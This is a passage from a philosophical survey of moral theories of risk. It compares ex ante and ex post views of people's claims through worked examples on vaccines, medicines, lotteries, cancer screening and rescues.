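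If this is right, his view permits much of ordinary life. Car crashes, building accidents and falling aircraft debris are all chancy in this sense, so each person's claim against them is tiny. Lethal allergies are not chancy, because the allergic person already has the condition. Permitting so much of ordinary life gives the objective view a clear advantage over the ex post view.

But his reply makes it hard to distinguish the two kinds of risk. The ministry cannot choose to give Vaccine 3* only to children without the trait, just as a person cannot choose the exact force of a coin toss. If risks are objective whenever we lack a more precise option, Vaccine 3* is objectively risky too. Steuwer can say that genes, unlike the positions of particles, are part of how biology describes the child. He then needs to explain why a description in terms of genes should count morally when one in terms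 of particles does not.

Another practical difficulty is that doctors often do not know why a vaccine fails. Suppose the ministry thinks there is some chance that Vaccine 2 fails because of a hidden trait. If it discounts a doomed child's claim of 8 by that chance, the claim outweighs the opposing claim of 2 once the chance exceeds about 25 percent. Steuwer rightly says that we often have some evidence about the mechanism. But a theory that gives so much weight to objective risk must then reintroduce epistemic probability to decide how far to trust that evidence.

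The view also doesn't treat all lives alike. It would permit using a truly random device that kills ten Californians to save one man's leg, because each person's risk would be only 1 in 4 million. Steuwer accepts this, but thinks a large enough number of expected deaths can override the verdict, much as many people think preventing a catastrophe can justify violating someone's rights.

Steuwer does not always favour people whose fate is settled. In a case he adapts from Hare, you can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a coin to decide which of two others to save. The northerner has a claim of 10 and the southerners have claims of 5 each. If claims of 5 are strong enough to be added together against a claim of 10, the two sides balance. Steuwer thinks the southerners can also object that going north would distribute the chances of survival more unequally, so you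 should go south.

### Whether to find out

Frick considers a case where an expensive test could identify the doomed children. According to Rüger, Frick thinks the ministry may use the vaccine without the test. It could tell each child that, "given justifiable limits on the resources" available for looking into her case, the vaccine was very likely to benefit her. Rüger points out that if the ministry may go ahead when identifying the doomed children is expensive, it may certainly do so when identifying them is impossible, as with Vaccine 3*.

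Suppose the ministry could also make a small batch of Vaccine 1 and pay for a test to identify the 1,000 doomed children. It could then give them Vaccine 1 and the rest Vaccine 3*. Average utility would rise from 9.99 to 9.998, so on the epistemic ex ante view each child's claim to the test is 0.008. Any taxpayer who would lose more than that could refuse to pay for it. On the objective and ex post views, a doomed child's claim to the test is 8, and almost no taxpayer could refuse. So Frick's "justifiable limits" depend on how we measure the claims of unknown victims, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

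If the ministry can make only one vaccine, the ex ante view also gives it a reason not to restore the lost list, even if doing so is free. Without the list, the ministry will use Vaccine 3*, and each child's expected utility is 9.99. With the list, it will have to choose Vaccine 1, which gives each child 8. Every child therefore has a claim of 1.99 against restoring the list. Similarly, each hostage loses about 0.1 in expectation if you wipe the glass and see who is in the ordinary box.

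Free information normally can't make a person's prospects worse if she uses it to pursue the same goal. Here it can, because learning the names changes the ministry's goal from maximising each child's prospects to protecting the child with the strongest claim.

A defender of the ex ante view can point out that we often have good reason to decide before we know who will lose. For example, people buy health insurance before they learn who will fall ill, and everyone would be worse off if people could wait until then to buy it. The reasoning is similar, but the outcome is different, because insurance pays the people who turn out to be unlucky, whereas choosing Vaccine 3* leaves the unlucky to die so that the others can avoid a limp.

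It is also hard to see how the ministry could justify deliberately refusing to look. After the deaths, it would have to tell the parents of a doomed child that it could easily have found out that the vaccine would do nothing for her, and that it chose not to because it would then have had to save her. The decomposition test does not rule this out, since every child's prospects are better at the moment the ministry leaves the file closed. Steuwer and the ex post theorists avoid the problem because they would choose Vaccine 1 with or without the names, so they have no reason to avoid learning them.

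### The pull of identified victims

Psychologists have long thought that people care more about identified victims than about statistical ones. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein 2003) reports the experiment closest to Steuwer's distinction. Participants were given no personal information about anyone. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been picked than if they were about to be picked. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already selected the family their money would help.

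Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found in *Sympathy and callousness* that teaching people about the tendency to give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones made them give less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. That finding now looks doubtful, because the only replication listed in the paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, by Maier and colleagues (2024), found no identifiable victim effect (estimated effect size .000, 95 percent confidence interval .000 to .003).

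Neither result would show which view is right. If people feel more for identified victims, Frick can say that they are responding to a real difference in the strength of claims, and Rüger can say that they are biased. If the effect is close to zero, Rüger loses a convenient explanation of why people want to rescue Jones from the mine. The experiments also mostly measured donations, in which nobody has to choose between one person's life and many people's smaller losses. The 2007 work compared identifiable victims with statistics, whereas a child doomed under Vaccine 3* is a particular child whom nobody can identify.

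## Checking the rule for consistency

A ministry that bases claims on each child's prospects can have a reason not to recover a lost list of names, because it knows the list would lead it to choose a different vaccine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that choosing in this way is irrational, because someone who can already tell what the missing facts would lead her to choose should choose it without them.

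### Adam and Bill

Adam and Bill are ten-year-old boys who will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can use a resource of her own to make one of two medicines, and both boys will get the same one. The equal medicine will leave each of them with a considerable visual impairment, so that they can make out basic shapes at a moderate distance but can't recognise a friend across the street. The gamble will leave one boy with excellent vision and the other with a severe impairment, only a little better than blindness. Each boy has an even chance of getting excellent vision.

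Excellent vision scores 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65. The scores describe how an ideally rational guardian, thinking only of one boy's interests, would choose between gambles for him. The guardian would be indifferent, for example, between a certain 0.8 and an even chance of 1 or 0.6.

| Medicine | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected utility for each boy |
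|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gamble | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The gamble has the higher expected utility for both boys, so ex ante Pareto requires Teresa to choose it. But Teresa also cares about inequality. If she knew that Adam would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine, because she thinks sparing Bill the severe impairment is worth a small loss in the total, from 1.65 to 1.6. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine to spare Adam.

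Under the *principle of full information*, if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turn out to be, you should rank them that way now. Teresa knows she would prefer the equal medicine whatever the facts, so the principle requires her to choose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should reject ex ante Pareto in this case. They also extend the principle to cases where the facts might make you prefer one option but could never make you prefer the other. So even if the gamble would give both boys 0.8 whenever Adam was unlucky, Teresa should still choose the equal medicine.

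Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends much the same principle under the name of dominance. He imagines an omniscient being who shares the chooser's values. If it could advise her, she should obviously follow the advice, and when the advice would be the same in every case, she can work it out herself. In his example, a climate change will either help people near the poles and harm people in low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either result would be much worse overall than no change, but each person might gain or lose, so nobody's expected utility need fall. Under a theory based only on people's expected utility, the change then counts as harmless, even though each of its possible results counts as a catastrophe.

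Teresa might try to justify the gamble by telling each boy that it was the best she could do for him on the evidence, and that a guardian with the same evidence would have agreed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's agreement is worth little if it depends on ignorance. Suppose Teresa knows that Adam will be lucky, but Bill's guardian doesn't and approves of the gamble. She can't justify the gamble to Bill by citing that approval. She also couldn't cite it if she could have found out the result without effort or expense and had not bothered. They think she should ask what two fully informed guardians would tell her. She can't know which one would object to the gamble, but she knows that one would and that she would side with him.

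In both of those comparisons, though, somebody has the missing information or could easily get it, whereas in the original case nobody can. Someone who thinks unavoidable ignorance differs from avoidable ignorance can accept the verdict on both comparisons and still approve of the gamble, so the argument against her depends on the principle itself.

### Where the principle does not apply

If Teresa were treating only Adam, she would want the gamble if she knew he would be lucky and the certain medicine if she knew he would not. Her ranking of the two depends on the facts, so the principle does not apply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she may then reasonably do what is best for him in expectation. The same is true if both boys are certain to share the same fate. They can therefore accept Frick's claim that we should give Ann the vaccine with the better prospect. Their disagreement with Frick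 is about what follows when there are many children.

Ignorance can also be part of what makes an option good. Someone choosing between going for a run and watching the Oxford–Cambridge boat race may enjoy the race only if she does not know who will win. To apply the principle, she has to compare the run with watching in ignorance while Oxford wins, and with watching in ignorance while Cambridge wins.

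A third limit, which matters more for the vaccines, is that the principle applies only if the ranking is the same in every possible state of the world, however improbable. It therefore covers the hostages in opaque boxes and Vaccine 3*, under which exactly 1,000 unidentified children will die in every state. Strictly, it does not cover Vaccine 2, because there is a minute chance that every child will survive unharmed, and a minister who knew this would happen would prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1.

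Extending the principle of full information to near-certainty does not fix this. A homeowner can be almost certain that she would not buy fire insurance this year if she knew the future, but buying it is still sensible because a fire would cost her so much. An ex post theorist who objects to Vaccine 2 therefore needs a rule, such as ranked claims, for weighing improbable states. Any reasonable rule will give almost no weight to a state as improbable as the one in which every child survives, but the principle does not supply such a rule.

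The example of Adam and Bill also depends on giving extra weight to the worse off. If Adam is the lucky one, he loses 0.2 with the equal medicine, while Bill loses only 0.15 with the gamble. If Teresa only compared the sizes of these losses, she would choose the gamble even when she knew who would win. To prefer the equal medicine, she must give each unit of Bill's loss over a third more weight than each unit of Adam's. The square-root method gives Bill's loss less extra weight than that. The square roots of 1 and 0.65 add up to 1.806, while those of 0.8 and 0.8 add up to 1.789. A prioritarian who uses this method would choose the gamble whether or not she knew who would win, so she has no reason from this example to reject ex ante Pareto.

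### Three people and the strongest claim

For a contractualist who compares claims purely by size, an example in which a gamble raises everyone's expected utility, yet in every state someone loses more than anyone else gains, needs at least three people. If there were only two, the gamble would lower their combined utility in every state, so it could not raise expected utility for both. With three people, one person's loss can be larger than either of the others' gains but smaller than their combined gains.

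Ann, Bob and Cath can each get 9 for certain, or they can enter a lottery in which one of them, picked at random, gets 7.5 and the others get 10. The lottery gives each of them an expected utility of (10 + 10 + 7.5) ÷ 3, or about 9.17. Three conditions that many people find attractive conflict in this case: full information, ex ante Pareto and non-aggregation under certainty. Non-aggregation under certainty here means that when we know who will get what, one claim of 1.5 outweighs two claims of 1.

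The proof is short:

1. Suppose we knew that Ann would lose the lottery. She would have a claim of 1.5 against it, while Bob and Cath would each have a claim of 1 against the equal option. By non-aggregation, we should give everyone 9.
2. The same holds if Bob would lose, and if Cath would lose.
3. One of them must lose, so by full information we should give everyone 9 now.
4. The lottery gives each of them 9.17 in expectation, so by ex ante Pareto we should hold the lottery.

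Nobody can do both, so nobody can consistently accept all three conditions.

The same conflict arises for any theory on which no number of smaller gains can outweigh a larger loss, because we can keep adding people until the gains total more than the loss, and then let chance decide who bears it. A limited aggregationist may avoid the conflict over Ann, Bob and Cath, because she may think that a claim of 1 is relevant to a claim of 1.5. She would then add the two smaller claims and hold the lottery even if she knew who would lose. But she also thinks that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. On the figures used in Death versus Headaches, she faces the same conflict over a lottery that kills one person at random to spare the rest of a group of more than ten million a headache.

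The conflict disappears on Mahtani's preferred reading of ex ante Pareto, because "whoever loses the lottery" is certain to get 7.5 from it. But on that reading, Frick could no longer use Vaccine 2 as an example either.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a more general result that does not require anyone to imagine having an equal chance of being each person. In the version given by Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) in *Accounting for ex ante Fairness in ex post Welfare Assessment*, a society that ranks risky options by expected utility and satisfies ex ante Pareto must rank them by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Each person's weight is fixed, so being badly off cannot increase it. Society therefore can't give priority to the worse off, let alone refuse to add up smaller gains.

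A simplified argument for this result assumes that society is impartial, so it does not matter which person occupies which position.

1. Suppose Ann will certainly get 7.5 and Bob and Cath 10. By impartiality, this would be just as good if Bob or Cath were the one with 7.5.
2. A lottery to decide who gets 7.5 is therefore exactly as good as Ann's certain loss, whoever the loser turns out to be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle of full information to cases like this: if you would be indifferent between two options in every state, you should be indifferent now.
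3. The lottery has the same expected utility for everyone as giving each of them 9.17 for certain. Under the version of ex ante Pareto that covers indifference, the two are equally good.
4. It follows that giving 7.5 to Ann and 10 to each of the others is just as good as giving all three 9.17, and better than giving all three 9.

The same steps let us replace any distribution with its average, so in a group of fixed size only the total matters, even without risk. This is utilitarianism, at least if the numbers measure well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social preference under twofold uncertainty*, note that Amartya Sen denied that such sums are genuinely utilitarian, and that the debate is still unsettled. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, but need not measure how well off people are.

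There are three ways to avoid the inconsistency. Utilitarians let small gains add up even when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, describe the other two. One can keep ex ante Pareto and stop requiring society to rank risky options by expected utility, or one can weaken ex ante Pareto. Ex ante theorists like Frick drop the expected utility requirement, which commits them to rejecting full information. Ex post theorists weaken ex ante Pareto.

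Fleurbaey thinks ex ante Pareto is the principle to give up. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 2 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. Both are indifferent, so the indifference version of ex ante Pareto implies that the options are equally good. But the chooser already knows everything about the final distribution except who will lose, which doesn't matter to an impartial person. Fleurbaey gives priority to what the loser would want if he knew the result, over what the winner would want and over what both want before the toss.

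Some ex post methods override people's prospects even when there is no inequality to avoid. A common method gives extra weight to low scores and then averages the weighted scores over the possible states. Suppose the gamble leaves Adam and Bill either both with 1 or both with 0.65. If the extra weight is large enough, this method rejects the gamble, although the gamble is better for each boy and can't make them unequal. Fleurbaey's alternative first replaces each outcome with its "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels.

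One way to give strong weight to low scores is to use their harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The harmonic mean of 1 and 0.65 is 0.788. If exactly one boy will be lucky, the gamble is therefore worth 0.788 in either state, and Teresa should choose the equal medicine at 0.8. If the boys share a fate, the gamble is worth 1 or 0.65, which averages 0.825, so she should choose the gamble. Both choices seem right, but under the harmonic mean enough small gains can still outweigh a large loss. Fleurbaey's strictest version prevents this by averaging the utility of the worst-off position over the states and using the next-worst position only to break a tie. This is close to Steuwer's ranking of victims, but it ranks people by how well off they are, not by how much they lose.

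### A cost for the ex post side

Fleurbaey identifies a serious problem for his own approach. Suppose Ann and Bob have three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 | 2 each |
| Only Ann gambles | Ann 4.1, Bob 2 | Ann 0.1, Bob 2 | Ann 2.1, Bob 2 |
| They share a gamble | Ann 2.9, Bob 2.9 | Ann 0.9, Bob 0.9 | 1.9 each |

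It seems that Ann should be free to take a gamble that is good for her and does not affect Bob, so the second option is better than the first. The shared gamble is bad for both of them, so the first option is better than the third. Ann's gamble is therefore better than the shared one. But whichever way the coin lands, the shared gamble leads to an equal outcome with a total only 0.3 lower. Someone sufficiently opposed to inequality would prefer the shared gamble in both states, so by full information she should prefer it now.

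She therefore has to object to some risks that affect only the person who takes them. In practice, only the dead face no risk, so the approach may make decisions about the future depend on how well off past generations were. Fleurbaey calls this "a quite serious challenge", although he thinks the consequences are less strange than they sound. His approach would mostly recommend avoiding risks that might leave people's descendants worse off than their ancestors, which resembles common ideas about sustainability.

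A theorist who compares only the sizes of people's losses avoids this contradiction. If the shared gamble replaces Ann's gamble, Ann loses 1.2 and Bob gains only 0.9 on heads, while Bob loses 1.1 and Ann gains only 0.8 on tails. The theorist therefore prefers Ann's gamble in both states. But her rule can be inconsistent even without risk. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cath can get 7, 8 and 9, or 8, 9 and 7, or 9, 7 and 8. Moving from the first option to the second gives Ann and Bob 1 more each but Cath 2 less, so the rule ranks the first above the second. By the same reasoning, it ranks the second above the third and the third above the first. She can call it a three-way tie when all three are available, since the strongest claim against each is then 2. But then her ranking of two options depends on whether a third is available.

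### Fair lotteries

If Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one of them can have, most people think it fairer to toss a coin than simply to give the prize to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of example against Harsanyi in 1967. Bardier and colleagues compare it with an objection by Broome, using three options with the same expected total:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
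| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Coin toss for one prize | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Prize to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between giving Ann the prize, the coin toss and the shared fate. Diamond prefers the coin toss to giving Ann the prize because it gives both people the same prospects. Broome objects that the shared fate is better than the coin toss because it guarantees an equal outcome.

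The ex ante view explains Diamond's preference easily. Suppose we can give the prize to Ann, give it to Bob or toss a coin. Giving it directly to either person leaves the other with a claim of 1, while nobody has a claim of more than 0.5 against the toss. The ex post view has more trouble explaining the preference, because one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 whether we toss the coin or give Ann the prize. If only those numbers matter, the principle of full information requires an impartial chooser to be indifferent between the two options.

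Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the description of an outcome may have to include the chances people had. Some philosophers think that lotteries are fair only because they prevent favouritism. If so, Teresa has no reason to hold one, since everyone knows she is impartial. Others think that chances themselves should be shared out fairly. Bob's chance does nothing for his well-being once he has lost, but he did have one. If this makes his loss less unfair, then the coin toss leads to a better outcome than giving Ann the prize outright, whichever way the coin lands. The principle of full information then favours the toss.

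Counting past chances also answers an old objection that Fleurbaey mentions. Once the coin has landed, the winner is certain to get the prize and the loser is certain not to, so someone who wants equal chances seems to have a reason to keep tossing it. If Bob's past chance still counts, a second toss is unnecessary.

A drawback of this solution is that the argument about Adam and Bill no longer settles what Teresa should do. The gamble leaves one boy severely impaired after a fair chance of full sight, and she has to decide how far that chance makes up for the inequality. On the harmonic-mean weighting, the gamble is worth 0.788 and the equal medicine 0.8, so giving even a little weight to the fair chance would reverse the result. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that the answer depends on how much weight each consideration deserves.

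If an outcome can include the loser's past chances, an ex ante theorist can also include the fact that the gamble offered him better prospects than the equal medicine did. She can then say that the gamble is better in every state, and the principle of full information no longer counts against her. To rule this out, ex post theorists have to explain why an outcome should include a fair chance but not a good one. They can say that a fair chance concerns how Teresa treated one boy compared with the other, whereas a good prospect that came to nothing did nothing for the boy who lost. That is plausible, but it is very close to the original disagreement between the two sides.

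### Choosing under shared ignorance

Another ex ante reply is that knowledge changes what Teresa owes the boys. If she knows that Bill will lose, choosing the gamble means leaving him almost blind so that Adam can see better. If nobody knows who will lose, choosing the gamble means giving both boys the best prospects available. As with the boat race, her ignorance is then part of the option she chooses, so she can consistently rank the gamble taken in ignorance above the equal medicine in both states.

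This reply makes the ex ante view consistent, but it puts Teresa in the same position as the ministry with the lost list. If someone handed her the lucky boy's name in a sealed envelope, she would have a reason not to open it. Ignorance affects how much we blame people for bad results, but it is harder to see why it should make Bill's near-blindness easier to justify when Teresa knew all along that one of the boys would go nearly blind.

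The ex ante view is more convincing when the chooser acts on behalf of the people affected. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if Adam and Bill had each appointed Teresa to pursue his expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what both of them wanted. They think a stranger is different because nobody has given her that job.

The ex ante theorist can also appeal to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults with the same information as Teresa, both would ask for the gamble, and it may seem disrespectful to refuse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to preferences based on poor information promotes anyone's autonomy. They also point out that people have a right to decide only certain things. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so refusing does not interfere with any choice that is rightfully Adam's or Bill's.

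The doubt about poor information goes too far. Patients decide whether to have an operation without knowing how it will turn out, and we respect those decisions partly because nobody knows. The point about rights is stronger, but it depends on who owns the medicine. If the two men had bought it together and asked Teresa only to administer it, she would have no right to substitute the equal version. Public health falls in between, because a ministry spends money it collected from the people it treats.

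### Unanimity for different reasons

Unanimous agreement can also carry little weight when people agree for opposite reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many people and products that the old way of life disappears, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact while making life a little more convenient. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that an international organisation should not treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

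His objection does not apply directly to Adam and Bill, because their guardians agree about the probabilities and neither has made a mistake. But many theorists already give little weight to agreement between people with different beliefs, and Fleurbaey thinks that agreement based on shared ignorance similarly deserves less respect than what people would want if they knew the facts.

Mongin also gives an example in which an observer should reject a judgement that everyone shares. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each will think the other has probably drawn a black ball, so only someone who drew a white one will say "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is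 even. She knows more than either of them because she can combine their answers.

Teresa's position is similar to the observer's in one respect. Each guardian cares only about his own boy's odds, while she has to consider both boys together, and there is no uncertainty about how the gamble will turn out for the pair. But the observer learns that both people's judgements are false, whereas each guardian is still right that the gamble is a good bet for his boy.

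Mongin and Pivato propose a compromise that applies the Pareto principle only to risks whose probabilities everyone agrees on. This resolves the bridge example but does not help someone who refuses to aggregate, because Adam's and Bill's guardians agree on the probabilities, and the rule Mongin and Pivato derive is again a weighted sum.

### The 2009 mammogram decision

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49. On their account, the Task Force judged that the expected burdens slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, once it counted the distress and physical harm caused by testing and follow-up tests, and recommended against routine screening. But without screening, more women would die early of cancers that doctors could have found in time.

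An invented example shows how the views differ. Suppose each woman loses 10 points if she dies early and 0.006 from being tested, and screening reduces her risk of early death by 1 in 2,000. The lower risk is worth 0.005 to her, so screening leaves her 0.001 worse off in expectation, and ex ante Pareto rules it out. Screening 100,000 women would save about 50 lives. If we knew which women would be saved, a non-aggregative theory would compare a claim of 10 with claims of 0.006 and require us to screen everyone.

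The real decision is more complicated than Teresa's. With full information, the Task Force would want to test only the women whom testing would save. Without it, the options are to screen everyone or nobody, so the principle has to compare those two. Some women would also suffer much more than others from unnecessary treatment. Many people would think it excessive to screen women in their twenties, but the same reasoning could support it as long as it saved a few lives and no single woman's burden from testing came close to an early death.

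Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not conclude that the Task Force was wrong. Women would still choose for themselves whether to have the test, and insofar as doctors and Task Force members act as each woman's agents, they should not advise her to do what is bad for her in expectation. But the members are also public officials responsible for the fair distribution of health. Suppose they could take money from services that give every woman a modest benefit and use it to reduce false alarms until screening was no longer a net burden. Doctors could then honestly recommend it. The transfer and screening together might still leave each woman slightly worse off in expectation than if there were neither, so choosing them would violate ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the officials would have reason to choose this combination if it led to a better distribution of health.

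This conclusion is more modest than one might expect from the argument about Adam and Bill. It applies ex ante reasoning to the advice a doctor gives a patient, but not to the policy that determines what the doctor can offer.

### Which view meets which condition

The table includes two conditions besides the three that conflict. "Pareto for a shared fate" requires ex ante Pareto only when everyone is certain to end up equally well off. "Fair lotteries" requires preferring a coin toss for a prize to giving it to one person outright, without counting past chances as part of the outcome.

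| View | No number of headaches outweighs a death | Full information | Ex ante Pareto | Pareto for a shared fate | Fair lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epistemic ex ante claims (Frick) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective ex ante claims (Steuwer) | Yes | Only for facts already settled | Only for truly random risks | Yes | Only if truly random |
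| Ex post claims, ranked by loss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute priority for the worst-off position in each state (Fleurbaey's strictest version) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average of equally distributed equivalents, with limited priority for the worse off (Fleurbaey) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average of weighted scores over the possible states | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extra weight for people with poor prospects | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

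## Adding up weaker claims when they are risky

Limited aggregationists think that enough lost legs can outweigh one death but that no number of headaches can. When harms are uncertain, they must also decide whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is more like a lost leg or a headache, since the probability is low but the possible harm is severe.

### Discounting first or testing first

Francis describes a lottery that will randomly select 800 of New York's eight million residents to die. We can either save those 800 or save a Californian called Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected.

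Limited aggregation needs a threshold for relevance. Suppose a claim is irrelevant if the strongest competing claim is at least six times as strong. Ted's claim is 10 on the scale used for the vaccines, so a competing claim is relevant only if it is stronger than 1.67. We can discount each New Yorker's claim for risk before applying this test, or apply the test to the full harm and discount afterwards.

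| | Discounting first | Testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that faces the test | 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 | 10 |
| Relevant to Ted's claim? | No | Yes |
| Weight added per New Yorker | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total for eight million people | 0 | 8,000 |
| Whom to save | Ted | The New Yorkers |

If we discount first, the number of New Yorkers makes no difference. Even if eight billion people faced the same risk and 800,000 of them would die, we would still have to save Ted. If we test first, the New Yorkers' claims always add up to 10 times the expected number of deaths, so they outweigh Ted's once there are more than 10,000 New Yorkers.

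Discounting first also makes the answer change abruptly with small changes in risk. If each person's risk of death is 17 percent, her claim is 1.7, which is relevant, and six such people outweigh Ted. At 16 percent, her claim is 1.6, which is irrelevant, so even a million such people do not outweigh him, although 160,000 of them would be expected to die. Any threshold produces a jump somewhere, but here it falls between people who face the same death at almost the same odds.

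Francis makes the problem more extreme by replacing Ted's life with his left hand, and the New Yorkers with a quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy, a trillion of whom will be killed by lottery. Each person's risk of death is only one in a million, so discounting first implies that we should save Ted's hand rather than the trillion lives.

Steuwer has defended the ex ante answer for objective risks like these. According to Francis, Steuwer argues that it begs the question to describe saving Ted as leaving 800 people to die, rather than as leaving eight million people each with a small chance of dying. Francis replies that both descriptions are true and that appealing to the deaths does not beg the question.

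Frick would say that considerations of well-being eventually outweigh Ted's claim. Seth Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, calls this kind of reply a dead end and cites Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017). If enough well-being can outweigh a person's claim, enough headaches can outweigh a death. Frick could restrict which kinds of well-being count. But Francis points out that a principle on which 800 deaths could outweigh Ted's death, but no number of headaches could, would already be an adequate theory of limited aggregation under risk, so Frick would no longer need a separate principle about claims.

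### What one person may ask of another

Voorhoeve originally explained why some claims are irrelevant by appealing to what people may put first when their own interests are at stake. In Lazar's version, Yolanda could either cure her own headache or save a stranger, Xavier, from death. She would have to save Xavier, so neither she nor anyone else with a headache can reasonably ask us to cure it instead. But she would not have to give up her legs for him, so we may add her claim to keep them to other people's similar claims. Voorhoeve later appealed to sympathy instead. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarises this account as holding that the loss of a finger deserves less sympathy when someone else is dying.

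The original test seems to favour discounting first. A New Yorker would plausibly have to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to save Ted from certain death. If so, she can't ask us to protect her instead of him. The same is true of every other New Yorker, so none of the eight million claims counts against Ted's.

Lazar thinks it is a mistake to consider the New Yorkers only one at a time. We should also ask whether Ted would have to give up his life to prevent 800 deaths. He thinks people can have duties to a group that they would not have to any single member. For example, you could have a duty to give up both your legs so that enough other people could each keep one.

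He supports this with a case about two terrorist attacks, one in a subway station and one in an airport lounge. Each would kill 100 people on average, but more people pass through the subway, so each of them faces a smaller risk. The danger you would have to accept to stop one of the attacks seems to depend on the 100 expected deaths and hardly at all on how many people share the risk. Strict one-to-one comparison can't explain this. It implies that you would have to accept the same danger to spare one person a 50 percent risk of death as to spare a billion people that risk.

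Lazar can compare one person with a group because he does not rely on contractualism. A contractualist would find this harder, because a group has no standpoint of its own from which to object. Even if she says that the question is still about what Ted in particular would have to do, the answer depends on adding up other people's risks, which she had hoped to avoid.

### The ambulance as a tie-breaker

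Testing first lets even the smallest risk of death count, so it faces Steuwer's problem of two rescues that are equal except that one needs an ambulance. If the ambulance imposes a combined one in a million risk of death on bystanders, their claims add up to 0.00001 after discounting, and the two sides' claims total 10 and 10.00001.

Steuwer objects that we would be required, not just permitted, to let the risk to bystanders settle the matter. The objection is strongest for people who would otherwise toss a coin. A fair toss would give the person who needs the ambulance a 50 percent chance of survival, which is worth 5 points to him, and we would be denying him that chance to spare the bystanders a loss of 0.00001.

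Someone who tests first can answer that relevance determines only which claims we may add up, and that we may also have other reasons. If fairness gives us a reason to hold a lottery, that reason could easily outweigh a one in a million risk. This seems a good reply, but it would also apply when something else gives one side slightly more at stake, so she would have to say how large a difference must be to override the case for a lottery.

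### Three uncertain rescues

We might avoid choosing between prospects and full harms by working out what claims people would have in each possible state of the world, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do with Adam and Bill, and then combining the results. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, tests three ways of doing this, each against a different rescue case.

In **Uncertain Rescue**, we can either rescue Anne, a miner trapped underground, or cure a very large number of sore throats. There is a tiny chance that Anne is already dead. If we test for relevance separately in each possible state of the world, the sore throats are irrelevant where she is alive but relevant where she is dead, because nothing there competes with them. When we then discount the relevant claims by their probability and add them across states, enough sore throats outweigh her life. Since any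 rescue might fail, limited aggregation applied in this way would almost never protect anyone in practice.

Lazar gives a similar example with numbers. Xavier has a 99 percent risk of death, and a billion other people have a 10 percent chance of all getting a headache. Saving his life is worth 1,000,000, and curing a headache is worth 1, or nothing if Xavier is also ill. Treating Xavier is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000. (Lazar's table has 999,000, but the result is the same.) Treating the others is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000,000, or 1,000,000. Treating the others is therefore worth more, because of a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will have headaches and Xavier will be well.

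In **Desperate Rescue**, we can either send a rescue team for Anne, who is almost certainly dead, or relieve a large group of people of moderate chronic pain, which Steuwer assumes is not relevant to certain death. If we compare undiscounted claims across states, the possibility that Anne is alive makes the pain irrelevant, so we would have to send the team however small that possibility was.

Steuwer's **Anonymous Rescue** tests the remaining method, which discounts claims before comparing them across states. A ship carrying 10,000 people is sinking. At most one is alive, we do not know who, and there is about a 50 percent chance that nobody is. Each person has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being alive, which reduces a claim of 10 to 0.0005. We may therefore have to provide a small benefit to a large group instead of attempting a rescue. Yet if we knew which passenger might be alive, her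 claim would be 5, and we would have to try to save her.

A defender of the last method might treat all the states in which someone is alive as one state, on the grounds that it does not matter who survives. Steuwer objects that this assumes what ex post theorists are trying to prove. If identities never matter, Teresa's gamble on Adam and Bill involves no risk, because one boy is certain to win and the other to lose.

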